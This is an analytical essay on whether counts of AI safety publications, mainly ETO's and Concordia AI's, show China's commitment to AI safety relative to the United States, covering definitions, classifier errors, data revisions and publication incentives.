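# Do publication counts reveal a country's commitment to AI safety?

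## What does it mean to read commitment from a count of papers?

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems, from biased decisions to the loss of human control over very capable models. Several organisations count the papers in this field by country. Journalists, policy analysts and other researchers use the totals to judge how seriously countries take the risks of AI, and they look especially at China, the main rival of the United States in advanced AI.

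The database of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, supports two opposite readings of China. Semafor reported on an early ETO analysis which found that 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 dealt with safety, compared with 1% of those by Chinese authors. Semafor said the low numbers raised questions about priorities in general. In American policy debate, people often go further and claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast made to rebut that claim, describes it as a standard way of ending an argument.

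Growth suggests the reverse, since in ETO's table for 2019 to 2024, China's output of safety papers rose by 365%, against 66% for the United States. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) took a growing number of papers, along with public statements and government documents, as evidence that China sees AI safety as increasingly urgent.

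Both figures can be right. The safety share is a country's safety papers divided by all its AI papers, so it stays low if the rest of its AI research grows as fast. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, safety research worldwide grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Growth rates can also mislead. The table that lists China's growth as 365% lists India's as 1,481%, but few people would conclude that India is four times as concerned about AI safety.

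Inferring motives from the number of publications is common in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) compares seven studies from one country with two from China and infers a difference in "level of interest". *Whose fairness?* (2026) infers the orientation of Chinese research on AI bias from a total of 60 papers. Neither inference is absurd, but each depends on assumptions that a count cannot support.

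### What goes into a count

A publication count is the number of papers on a subject that someone credits to a country in a given period. The first difficulty is deciding which papers are about AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what belongs to the field. They defend a broad definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias, misinformation and privacy. But they observe that many people in the field speak as if it dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems.

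ETO's definition is also broad but has different boundaries. It counts research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on bias, explainability, unusual or hostile inputs, and coordination between people and machines, but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

The two definitions also differ in whether a project's aims matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test depends on those aims, but no database records them. ETO had staff label a sample of articles, wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, and trained a classifier on the output of those rules. It therefore counts a paper if it resembles safety research, regardless of its authors' aims.

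Frontier AI safety is a much smaller field. It concerns the most capable general-purpose models and severe risks, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). ETO's broad total for China averages about 94 a month over 2019 to 2024. The two counts differ in period and method, but much of the gap probably comes from the range of topics each includes. Whether a count includes AI ethics also affects the total. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which separates safety from ethics, found 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers at the conferences it covered in 2025, so a definition that included both could nearly double the total.

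### Whose commitment, and at what price

An indicator is something people can count and use to represent something they cannot observe directly. Here, the number of papers represents commitment, meaning a country's willingness to give up money, talent, speed or freedom of action for safety.

A country does not have a single level of commitment to AI safety. Its government can be committed while its companies are not, or its researchers can be committed while neither the government nor the companies are. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that houses ETO, warns that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. This matters in China, where Sheehan found that much of the technical work on frontier AI safety came from groups at leading universities and relatively little from the leading AI companies. A national total weights each group by how much it publishes,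 which has little to do with its power over how models get built, so a hundred papers from university groups are weak evidence about a company's release policy.

Concern also differs from commitment. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, signed both a call to pause giant AI experiments and a statement on AI risk. Those signatures are good evidence of what he thinks, but they don't bind anyone who trains a model. China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in 2023. Sheehan left open whether it did so from concern or to keep its place in international talks, since the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. (In Chinese official texts, the word *anquan* can also mean either safety or security, including the policing of political content.) According to AI Frontiers' *Is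 China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and companies elsewhere had complied unevenly.

A country can also worry about AI risk and still reject a particular way of reducing it. The analyst Kendra Schaefer argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The episode was recorded after Chinese state media had dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development. If she is right, China's concern is real but does not make it willing to slow down.

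CSET's work on costly signals helps to place a paper on this scale. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

- tying hands, as with a public promise that is embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, such as money spent at the outset on test facilities
- instalment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing checks on AI systems
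- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and may later recover, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret

A safety paper looks most like the last of these. It takes months of work, which citations, a job or a better product may later make up for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also considers "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. The research behind a sound paper is hard to fake, but such a paper can easily appear without any national priority behind it.

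### From a priority to a counted paper

Reading commitment from a count of papers assumes that someone with authority makes safety a priority, that money and posts follow, that researchers do the work and publish it, and that a database records the result as safety research and credits it to the right country. Any of these steps can fail, so a country may make safety a priority and still have no papers counted. Papers can also appear without anyone in authority having made safety a priority.

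A paper on AI safety doesn't show that a government has made safety a priority, because a scientist's own interest is enough to produce one. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, co-authored a paper on catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence. China's leaders listened to Gao, yet Sheehan writes that it was at first unclear whether such worries were reaching government deliberations. A government can also act on a priority through rules. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* describes a filing and registration process for generative AI that resembles a licensing regime, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Whatever one thinks of those concerns, the process constrains companies and adds nothing to a publication count.

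Publication counts also depend on funding, and the evidence from China is unusually direct. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, rejects both the view that China is intrinsically less concerned about safety and the view that it is now "safety-pilled". Its author met talented people in Beijing who would gladly have worked on safety full-time, but found few jobs that would let them. Their concern doesn't appear in a count of papers because there are too few posts. Papers can also appear without such concern in the large state-backed laboratories, where safety is one function inside a broader mission and a team can write a safety paper on a budget approved for building models.

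An engineer who wants a camera system to cope with rain and dirty lenses may produce a paper that fits ETO's definition, which covers noise and corrupted inputs, without considering AI risk. An institution that does care about risk may focus on inspection, which it can do without publishing research papers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July. The companies were to receive certificates, and CAICT was to publicise the results.

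Incentives to publish also distort the count. Academics publish because their careers depend on it, and a fashionable subject attracts authors who care mainly about getting papers accepted. By contrast, ETO's *Documentation* says that military and commercial research may never reach open sources and that ETO cannot tell how much of it exists. Semafor noticed that OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in the Georgetown data, although OpenAI's chief executive said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety.

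Finally, the count depends on how the database assigns and selects papers. ETO credits a paper to China if at least one author lists a Chinese organisation, so a project led from Texas with one co-author in Beijing adds a full paper to each country's total. The classifier also lets in some papers that don't belong. ETO accepted labelling rules that were right at least 74% of the time on its development set. One of the clues it considered was the year of publication, which could distort a measure of growth, though it is unclear how much it affects the trend. ETO also misses Chinese research that has no English title or abstract. It leaves out all such articles because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain.

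Not all of these breaks damage every comparison. If the same fraction of safety work goes unpublished each year, the growth rate is still accurate. If the English filter removes the same proportion of safety papers as of other AI papers, the safety share is still accurate. Comparisons become misleading when a distortion changes over time or affects one country or subject more than others. For example, a new reward for labelling work as "safety" would raise measured growth even if nobody's priorities changed, and discussing a country's safety policy in Chinese would lower its measured total without weakening the policy.

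### Why a correct count can mislead

Even a perfect database would not solve this, as crime figures show. In England and Wales, police record offences, and the government surveys people about whether they have been victims. In the year to March 2017, police forces recorded 458,021 more offences than in the year before. Over the same period, the survey's estimate, excluding fraud and computer misuse, fell from 6.3 million incidents to 5.9 million, according to Police Professional's *Big crime recording rises as CSEW shows massive drop*. The two series don't cover identical offences, but they can move in opposite directions without either being miscounted. Many victims never go to the police, and forces had been getting better at recording the cases they heard about. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, from the British statistics regulator (OSR), therefore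 treats the police series as a better indicator of police activity than of trends in crime.

A count of safety papers is much like a count of recorded crimes, but it is harder to check. Statisticians can compare recorded crime with the survey, but nobody runs a survey of national commitment to AI safety. Anyone who wants to test a publication count therefore has to look for actions that require some sacrifice, in budgets, staffing, rules and delayed releases.

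### Activity, capacity and commitment

A count of papers can at least show activity. For example, it can show that people at Chinese organisations wrote several thousand English-language papers that fit a broad definition of AI safety research. This claim depends only on the database, and anyone can check it by reading a sample of the papers. ETO goes no further in its advice. In its documentation, it calls research an incomplete indicator and warns against using the Almanac alone to decide which country is ahead.

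A stronger claim is that the country has capacity, meaning people, equipment and skills that could go into safety work if asked. For this claim, the quality of the research matters more and the motive behind it matters less, since a researcher who learned to break image classifiers for a doctorate still knows how to break them. Tsinghua University ranks first in ETO's table of highly cited safety papers for 2019 to 2024, with 145, which is respectable evidence of skill even allowing for foreign co-authors. But skill in the broad field may not carry over to narrower work such as evaluating frontier risks, which AI Frontiers judged far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain, despite a significant step forward in 2025.

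Commitment is the strongest claim. It needs the whole chain of inference, plus a reason to think that there would be fewer papers without the commitment. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false, makes this second requirement exact. Growth from a low base is not enough, and AI Frontiers similarly cautions against treating China's relative progress as a high absolute level of concern or action. Commitment depends on how a country ranks safety against other goals, which a count of papers doesn't show. A count of Chinese publications on AI safety would include, for example, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank described in AI Safety in China. The report acknowledges the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranks it a medium-to-low priority for governance, because the think tank considers it unlikely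 in the near term.

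## What do the counts say about China and the United States?

The United States ranks first in ETO's current figures, which cover English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 papers on AI safety, or 21% of the world total, while Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, or 12%. American papers were also cited more, averaging 48.1 citations each, compared with 35.5 for Chinese papers.

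American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024 and Chinese output by 365%, so the gap between the two countries was smaller by the end of the period than a comparison of six-year totals would show. If each grew at a steady yearly rate, China went from about 460 papers in 2019 to about 2,100 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500. On that trend, China would have passed the United States in 2025. These are rough estimates, and ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

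### How classifier errors affect the comparison

ETO's classifier makes mistakes, and they probably favor China. ETO staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand to train and test it, and other researchers at CSET independently labeled 256 of the same articles. The two groups agreed only 75% of the time, even though they used the same written definition.

The classifier did about as well as the people. In the test, staff had also marked about 73% of the articles it marked as safety research, and it found about 80% of all the articles staff had marked. In a world total, the wrongly included papers and the missed ones nearly cancel out, so a count of 100 stands for about 92 real safety papers.

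The classifier's errors may not cancel out in a comparison between countries. Papers that it wrongly includes come from the rest of AI research, and China produces far more of that. ETO credits China with 459,932 AI papers for 2019 to 2024, against 261,681 for the United States. The country shares imply about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. If 27% of those don't belong, about 15,000 papers are wrongly included. Spread evenly over all AI research, they would account for about 3,800 papers in China's total and 2,100 in the American one. The American lead in real safety papers would then be more than three to one, compared with 1.7 to one in the raw counts.

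That is close to a worst case, because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on papers that resemble safety research, and those are probably split between countries more like real safety papers than like AI papers in general. The Chinese-language papers that ETO misses have the opposite effect, since leaving them out lowers China's count. Neither error is large enough to cast doubt on the American lead in the six-year total, at least among papers in English, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

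### How the ranking depends on the measure

The table below uses one edition of ETO's data throughout. The ratios and percentages in its lower rows are calculations from ETO's published figures.

| Measure, 2019–2024 | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 261,681 | 459,932 | China, 1.8 to 1 |
| AI safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
| Highly cited safety papers | 1,643 | 916 | United States, 1.8 to 1 |
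| Highly cited papers as a share of the country's safety papers | 13.9% | 13.5% | About level |
| Safety share | 4.5% | 1.5% | United States, 3.1 to 1 |
| Specialisation ratio | 1.5 | 0.48 | United States, 3.1 to 1 |
| Growth in safety papers | 66% | 365% | China |
| Growth in safety share | 23% | 112% | China |

The American safety share is now about three times the Chinese share. It was about five times as large in ETO's 2024 release, the source of Semafor's 5% and 1% figures.

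A country's specialisation ratio is its share of the world's AI safety papers divided by its share of the world's AI papers. A ratio of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of the country's AI research as it does worldwide. The American ratio is 21% divided by 14%, or 1.5, and China's is 12% divided by 25%, or 0.48. Because ETO rounds its shares to whole percentages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 1.6 for the United States and from about 0.45 to 0.51 for China. Chinese researchers therefore put roughly half as much of their AI work into safety as researchers worldwide.

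China's ratio has not moved since the 2024 release. For 2017 to 2022, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave China 12% of safety papers, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* gave it 25% of all AI papers, which also makes 0.48. Yet the growth figures show that China's safety share more than doubled between 2019 and 2024: safety papers multiplied by 4.65 and AI papers by 2.19, and the first divided by the second is 2.1. Both can be true because safety research was gaining ground nearly everywhere. The world total went from about 30,000 safety papers among 1.2 million AI papers in the first edition to about 56,000 among 1.85 million in the current one. China kept pace with that movement but did not get ahead of it. (The two periods share four years, so the ratio could not have changed quickly in any case.)

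ETO's safety page has a second country table, for citations, which lists 1,643 papers for the United States and 916 for China. Its shares imply a total of about 5,600 papers, a tenth of all the safety papers. This matches the "top-cited" view in ETO's documentation, which covers the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

The American lead in highly cited safety papers is almost the same as in the plain count. Of the safety papers with an American author, 13.9% reached the top tenth by citations, compared with 13.5% of those with a Chinese author. The gap is wider in AI research as a whole, at 16.4% against 13.0%, so by this measure Chinese papers compare better with American ones in safety than in AI generally. In the 2024 release, Chinese safety papers reached the top tenth slightly more often than American ones. China had 12% of all safety papers and 20% of the highly cited ones, while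 the United States had 40% and 58%.

Some of the gap in average citations between American and Chinese papers comes from age. American output grew slowly, so a larger share of American papers date from the early years and have had longer to collect citations. The top-cited view sorts papers by year, which removes that advantage when selecting papers but not when averaging their citations. Among the selected papers, American ones average 235.3 citations and Chinese ones 171.8. These figures don't support the idea that China's total consists mostly of papers nobody reads, though citations measure attention, and a much-cited paper may have done little for safety.

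### China next to other countries and other fields

China's low safety share, 1.5%, is similar to Japan's 1.6% and India's 1.2%. A reader who takes China's share as proof that the country doesn't care about AI safety should draw nearly the same conclusion about Japan, though few people do.

China's rise is not unusual either. Nine countries appear in ETO's current top-ten tables for both safety and all AI research, which makes it possible to calculate how much safety's share of their AI research grew from 2019 to 2024. Japan's share doubled, as China's did, and France's rose by almost 90%. India's grew fivefold from a very low start. The American share rose least of the nine, by 23%, though it was already the highest. Much of China's apparent turn towards safety is therefore part of a shift in AI research that took place in many countries over the same years.

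Comparing safety with other branches of AI raises a similar doubt. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also gives figures for medical AI and for autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating agents. In medical AI, 21% of papers have an American author and 15% a Chinese one. The American specialisation ratio there is 1.5, the same as in safety, and China's is 0.6. In autonomy, the American ratio is 1.3 and China's is 0.76. China's ratio is below 1 in all three fields, partly because its very large output of AI papers leans towards other subjects. ETO's 2024 release noted that Chinese researchers leaned towards robotics and especially computer vision. But China's ratio is lowest in safety, so this general pattern doesn't fully explain it.

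Of all the growth rates, those in autonomy research most weaken the case for inferring commitment from growth. Chinese output there rose by 268% and American output by 28%. Measured as a multiple of its 2019 level, China's output therefore grew 2.9 times as much as America's. The corresponding figure is 2.8 in safety and 1.6 in AI research overall. China gained on the United States in safety about as fast as it did in self-driving cars and cooperating robots, where growing caution is an unlikely explanation. The two fields overlap somewhat, because ETO's definition of safety research includes work on AI systems that coordinate with people. But the similarity suggests that whatever increased Chinese work on autonomy may also have increased its work on safety, and anyone who infers concern from growth has to address that possibility.

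### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

A reader comparing ETO's first release with the current one might conclude that the United States was abandoning safety research. The figures from all three editions are below; the rounded paper counts are the shares multiplied by the totals.

| Years covered | Safety papers worldwide | American share | American papers | Chinese share | Chinese papers |
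|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

American output rose by about an eighth between the first two editions, which is what ordinary growth would produce when the period moves forward by a year. The American share fell because the world total rose by half. ETO reported an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, but that can hardly explain the whole increase. The two editions have five years in common, so 2023 alone would have needed at least 15,000 papers, half as many as the earlier edition found in six years. ETO keeps adding papers to past years as its sources supply them, so some of the increase was probably older work that it had not previously recorded.

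The second drop has a different cause, because this time the number of American papers fell as well. It fell even though American output was growing and the move from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 only replaced an early year with a later one. At the rate in the current table, the new period should have contained about 15,000 American papers, or roughly 27% of the world total. Slow growth relative to other countries therefore accounts for the fall from 30% to about 27%. The remaining fall, to 21%, must come from changes in the data, since papers published from 2019 onward should still be in the count.

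ETO made such changes between the two editions. When it announced the current one, it mentioned more accurate metadata on authors' affiliations, and the change log in its documentation lists a new model for matching authors to organisations in October 2025, along with updated data sources and subject categories. The new matching is the most likely cause of the missing American papers, although ETO does not connect the two. But it does not easily explain why the American share of safety papers fell by nearly half between the first and the current edition, while the American share of all AI papers fell only from 18% to 14%, about a fifth. Either the old affiliations were much worse for safety papers than for other AI papers, or the updated sources changed which safety papers were in ETO's data.

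If the new affiliations are better, the earlier editions gave American authors too much credit, and the well-known comparison of 5% with 1% exaggerated the gap between the countries. The American specialisation ratio would also have been too high, at 2.2 on the 2024 figures against 1.5 now. Comparisons over time are safest within a single edition, which applies the same matching to every year.

ETO includes papers without a recorded country in its world totals but not in any country's count, which affects all of these shares. The ten countries in its current safety table account for at most 57% of safety papers, while the ten in the table for all AI research account for up to 69%. Some of the difference must be work from smaller countries, but safety papers may also lack affiliation data more often than other AI papers. In that case, every country's safety share and specialisation ratio is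 too low. The comparison between China and the United States would still hold unless the unassigned papers came mainly from one of the two.

### Concordia AI's count of frontier papers

Concordia AI's series can show whether Chinese work on the narrower subject of frontier AI safety has grown. It covers only China, so it cannot show which country is ahead. Concordia AI also selects papers differently from ETO at nearly every step.

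For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, whereas ETO requires only one author at a Chinese organisation. Each paper had to study a frontier model, which in practice meant a large general-purpose model or a model for scientific research. Concordia acknowledged that this excluded many relevant papers on smaller systems, but it wanted a clearly defined set. It also left out military weapons and most of what it classed as AI security, such as protecting a model's files from theft. It sorted the papers into four subjects: alignment, which concerns making a system's aims and behaviour beneficial; robustness; monitoring, which includes testing for dangerous abilities and trying to explain how models work internally; and systemic safety, which covers wider problems such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse.

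This selection includes work by researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China on preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry. It also includes a set of tests from a Tianjin University group that covers signs of power-seeking in language models, and a ByteDance team's work on making models forget things they had learned. Two of these are hard to assign to a country. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and Concordia noted that researchers based in the United States had done relevant safety work for ByteDance. Concordia publishes its list, so readers who disagree can look up the papers. ETO's licences prevent it from releasing its raw data, although its online tools show some of it.

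The 2024 edition reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The next report covered May 2024 to June 2025. According to ZDNet Korea (2025), the monthly average rose from 11 to 26 within a year. The starting figure of 11 is close to the average of about ten a month across the 13 months in the earlier report, so it does not necessarily mean that output fell from 15.

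Concordia AI released its 2026 report on 14 July, according to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives two numbers from it, around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. These appear to be totals for single months, which are not comparable with the earlier averages because something as trivial as a conference deadline can make one month high or low. Comparing the earlier average of 26 with the 57 papers in April 2026 would suggest that output had more than doubled in under a year, while the two single months show a rise of 58%. EconoTimes also does not explain how papers were selected, so it is unclear whether Concordia was still counting the same kind of paper. The rises from 6 to nearly 15 and from 11 to 26 are firmer evidence, since each compares averages within one report.

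Even those rises may partly reflect the growth of frontier-model research as a whole. Concordia counts safety papers about frontier models, and research on such models has grown rapidly worldwide. ETO found more than 130,000 English-language papers on large language models for 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2022 and on chatbots in 2025. Concordia would count only her later papers, though she cared about safety just as much in 2022. To separate that effect from a real shift in priorities, one would have to divide Concordia's count by the total number of Chinese papers on frontier models.

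The change in research topics is harder to attribute to researchers adopting whichever models are popular. Concordia's 2024 report found little Chinese work on the inner workings of frontier models. By the 2025 report, according to ZDNet Korea, Chinese researchers had become active in that area, as well as in detecting deception by AI systems and aligning systems more capable than people. Replacing a small model with a large one would not by itself lead a researcher to those topics. They are also central to worries about losing control of AI, so they are better evidence of the researchers' own concern than any of the monthly totals.

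## Do publication incentives explain the number of papers?

Researchers everywhere need papers to build a career, and for years Chinese universities also paid cash for them. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 bonus policies that 100 Chinese universities issued between 1999 and 2016. A single paper in a journal covered by Web of Science, a large international publication database, could earn its author from $30 to $165,000. The biggest bonuses went to papers in *Nature* and *Science*, where the average bonus rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016. A paper in the far less selective *PLOS One* earned about $1,000. Newly hired professors had a basic salary of only about $3,100 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, so even an ordinary paper could be worth several months' pay.

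The amounts also depended on the university. In 2016, universities in the lowest of three tiers paid an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS One* paper, while those in the top tier paid $401. The leading universities already had plenty of papers and were starting to reward publication in prestigious journals instead. Zhejiang University paid $900 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2002 and nothing in 2015, while its bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000 to $45,000.

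Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with a radical increase in Chinese publishing, but they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. Growth in research funding is an obvious alternative explanation. Between 1995 and 2013, China's annual output of papers in Web of Science grew almost 18-fold, while its spending on research and development grew 34-fold. Output would surely have risen a great deal without the bonuses.

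The bonuses were also poorly suited to AI research. Most universities based them on a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite the journal, or on a ranking derived from it. But AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which have no impact factor. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computer scientists, publishes a list of recommended conferences and journals that matters more to them. The list sorts venues into three classes, which many departments use to decide which papers count towards a doctorate or a promotion.

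### The 2020 reform

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for papers in the Science Citation Index, the part of Web of Science that covers the natural sciences. They also told universities to stop basing hiring and promotion directly on the number of such papers, and advised against requiring them for a degree. Evaluators were to judge a few "representative works" on their merits instead. But the science ministry still counted papers presented at leading conferences as high-quality work, so AI researchers had much the same target as before.

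The reform did not stop the growth in AI papers. According to ETO, Chinese organisations' English-language output rose by 119% between 2019, the last year before the new rules, and 2024. Output might have risen faster without the rules, and comparing two years can't separate the reform's effect from that of the worldwide boom in AI.

### More papers everywhere

That boom is easy to see at the large conferences. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) received 16,092 submissions for 2026, 24% more than the year before, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Submissions had more than doubled in five years. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in the field, considered 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025 and accepted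 5,290.

CVPR's organisers did not break their figures down by country, but outside analysts have for other conferences. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, reports one researcher's analysis of the 5,356 papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Mainland Chinese institutions accounted for 43.7% and American ones for 31.9%. In the much smaller group of papers chosen for oral presentation, American institutions led Chinese ones by about 40% to 30%. China had also overtaken the United States at NeurIPS in 2025, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

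China's rise in AI publishing began long before AI safety became a popular subject. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. By this method, China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, although the 2025 figure is provisional and only about half of the papers record where their authors worked. China passed the United States in 2005 or 2006, and concern about advanced AI did not drive the increase in those years.

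AI writing assistance has since made papers easier to produce. The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves, because the chairs saw AI-written papers as an acute risk to peer review. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lets authors in the main track use AI to edit their text without reporting it. This probably helps people writing in a second language most, so it may have brought more Chinese research into English-language databases. The conference's rules are evidence that its organisers are worried, but they don't measure how many extra papers AI has produced.

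American and European researchers also face pressure to publish, though they usually aren't paid a set amount per paper. In the United States, a young academic's chance of a permanent post depends heavily on publications. In 1986, Britain began distributing research money to university departments based on their past performance. Quan and colleagues note that several other countries later paid individual scientists for articles in leading international journals. These systems differ from China's only in degree, which makes it harder to dismiss Chinese papers as products of incentives while taking American ones at face value.

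### Does Goodhart's law apply?

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once it is used as a target. Quan and colleagues describe an example from Heilongjiang University, where a Professor Gao published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal. He received more than half of the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. He kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal, so his total was a poor measure of his work's importance.

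AI safety differs from this case because the universities paid by journal or by citations, whatever the subject. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to distrust the total number of Chinese AI papers as a measure of scientific achievement. It is also a reason to distrust the raw number of safety papers, since some of them would not exist if careers didn't depend on publishing. But it gives no direct reason to think that publication incentives led researchers to choose safety over other subjects. That would change if, for example, a ministry began to reward safety papers because foreign governments saw them as a sign of good faith.

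### Testing for growth beyond the general boom

An incentive that doubles the output of every kind of AI paper doubles the number of safety papers but doesn't change their share of the total. Dividing the growth in safety papers by the growth in all AI papers therefore removes the effect of any incentive that acts on both equally. The table shows this ratio, calculated from ETO figures, and the same ratio for research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each growth factor is output in 2024 divided by output in 2019.

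| Growth factor, 2019–2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 4.65 | 1.66 |
| All AI papers | 2.19 | 1.35 |
| Safety papers relative to all AI papers | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Language-model papers | 7.91 | 3.88 |
| Language-model papers relative to all AI papers | 3.61 | 2.87 |

China published an estimated 2,100 AI safety papers in 2024, up from about 460 in 2019. If they had grown only as fast as its AI research overall, there would have been about 1,000 in 2024. General publication incentives, along with anything else that expanded the whole field equally, could explain those 1,000 papers but not the other 1,100.

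The remaining growth also occurred outside China, as safety's share of AI research rose in many countries. ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022 give a worldwide ratio of 1.9, close to China's 2.1. Chinese bonuses and promotion rules can't have caused a worldwide increase.

Errors in ETO's classifier could make the gap between the growth of Chinese safety research and that of AI research in general look smaller or larger than it is. Papers wrongly counted as safety research presumably increase at the same rate as AI research in general, so they make the gap look smaller. ETO's use of publication year as a clue could make it look larger.

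A more basic difficulty is that a reward offered equally for all papers can still favour some subjects. Gao's university paid for papers without aiming to promote crystallography, but he found that he could produce them quickly in that subject. If AI researchers can publish safety papers with similar ease, a general reward could raise the safety share even if no one in authority cared about safety.

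### What could favour safety papers in particular?

If bonuses were drawing people into safety research, it should have grown most at the lowest-tier universities, which paid the most. The available figures suggest the opposite, at least for the level of safety research. Tsinghua University, which is in the top tier, contributed to 14,290 AI papers in ETO's data, of which 588, or 4.1%, were safety papers. That is close to the American average of 4.5%, while the share for Chinese AI papers without a Tsinghua author is only 1.4%. This isn't conclusive, because the bonus figures are from 2016 and Tsinghua is one university, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-tier universities seeking bonuses produced China's safety papers.

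A more promising explanation is that safety research can often be done with few resources. The prominent topics ETO found within safety research include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from; algorithmic fairness; and detecting inputs unlike anything in a system's training data. A small team can study many of these topics with public data and a modest model, whereas training a new language model takes a great deal of computing. A team can also get results quickly by testing an existing system instead of building one.

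If safety papers had always taken fewer resources to produce than other AI papers, they should have made up a high share of papers all along, but China's safety share is low. Publication incentives could explain the growth in that share only if safety research came to need fewer resources relative to other AI research. This may well have happened after 2022, when researchers gained access to capable chatbots and freely downloadable models that someone else had paid to train. The change would have helped researchers in every country, which fits the worldwide rise in the safety share.

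The fashion for language models may also have raised the safety share. Many researchers moved to the topic, and according to ETO's figures, the number of papers on it grew faster than the number of safety papers in both countries. If language-model papers are more likely than other AI papers to deal with safety, that shift alone would raise the safety share.

The shift to language models is unlikely to explain the whole rise in China's safety share. Assuming steady growth, language-model papers went from 3.5% of China's AI papers in 2019 to about 13% in 2024. Suppose the proportion of papers dealing with safety stayed fixed over those years, both among language-model papers and among other AI papers. For the shift to explain the whole rise, about 12% of language-model papers and 0.5% of other AI papers would have to deal with safety. A ratio of more than 20 to 1 is hard to believe, especially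 for 2019, when much of the research on language models concerned ordinary tasks such as translation and classifying text. If the proportion for language-model papers were a more modest 4%, China's safety share would have grown by about a third, but it more than doubled.

For the United States, the same calculation gives 16% and 3.5%, a much smaller contrast. The popularity of language models could therefore explain much of the American increase, but probably only some of the Chinese one. The rest of the Chinese increase must come from researchers choosing safety more often within their research areas.

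Those researchers may have chosen safety because they were worried about AI, but it also offered a professional advantage. Chinese safety papers in ETO's data average 35.5 citations each, compared with 22.3 for all Chinese AI papers and 37.3 for Chinese papers on language models. American safety papers have an advantage too. A few very successful papers can raise an average, so a typical author may gain less. Still, a researcher in Beijing who cares only about citations has a reason to consider safety. Some universities once paid directly for citations, under 15 of the policies that Quan and colleagues collected.

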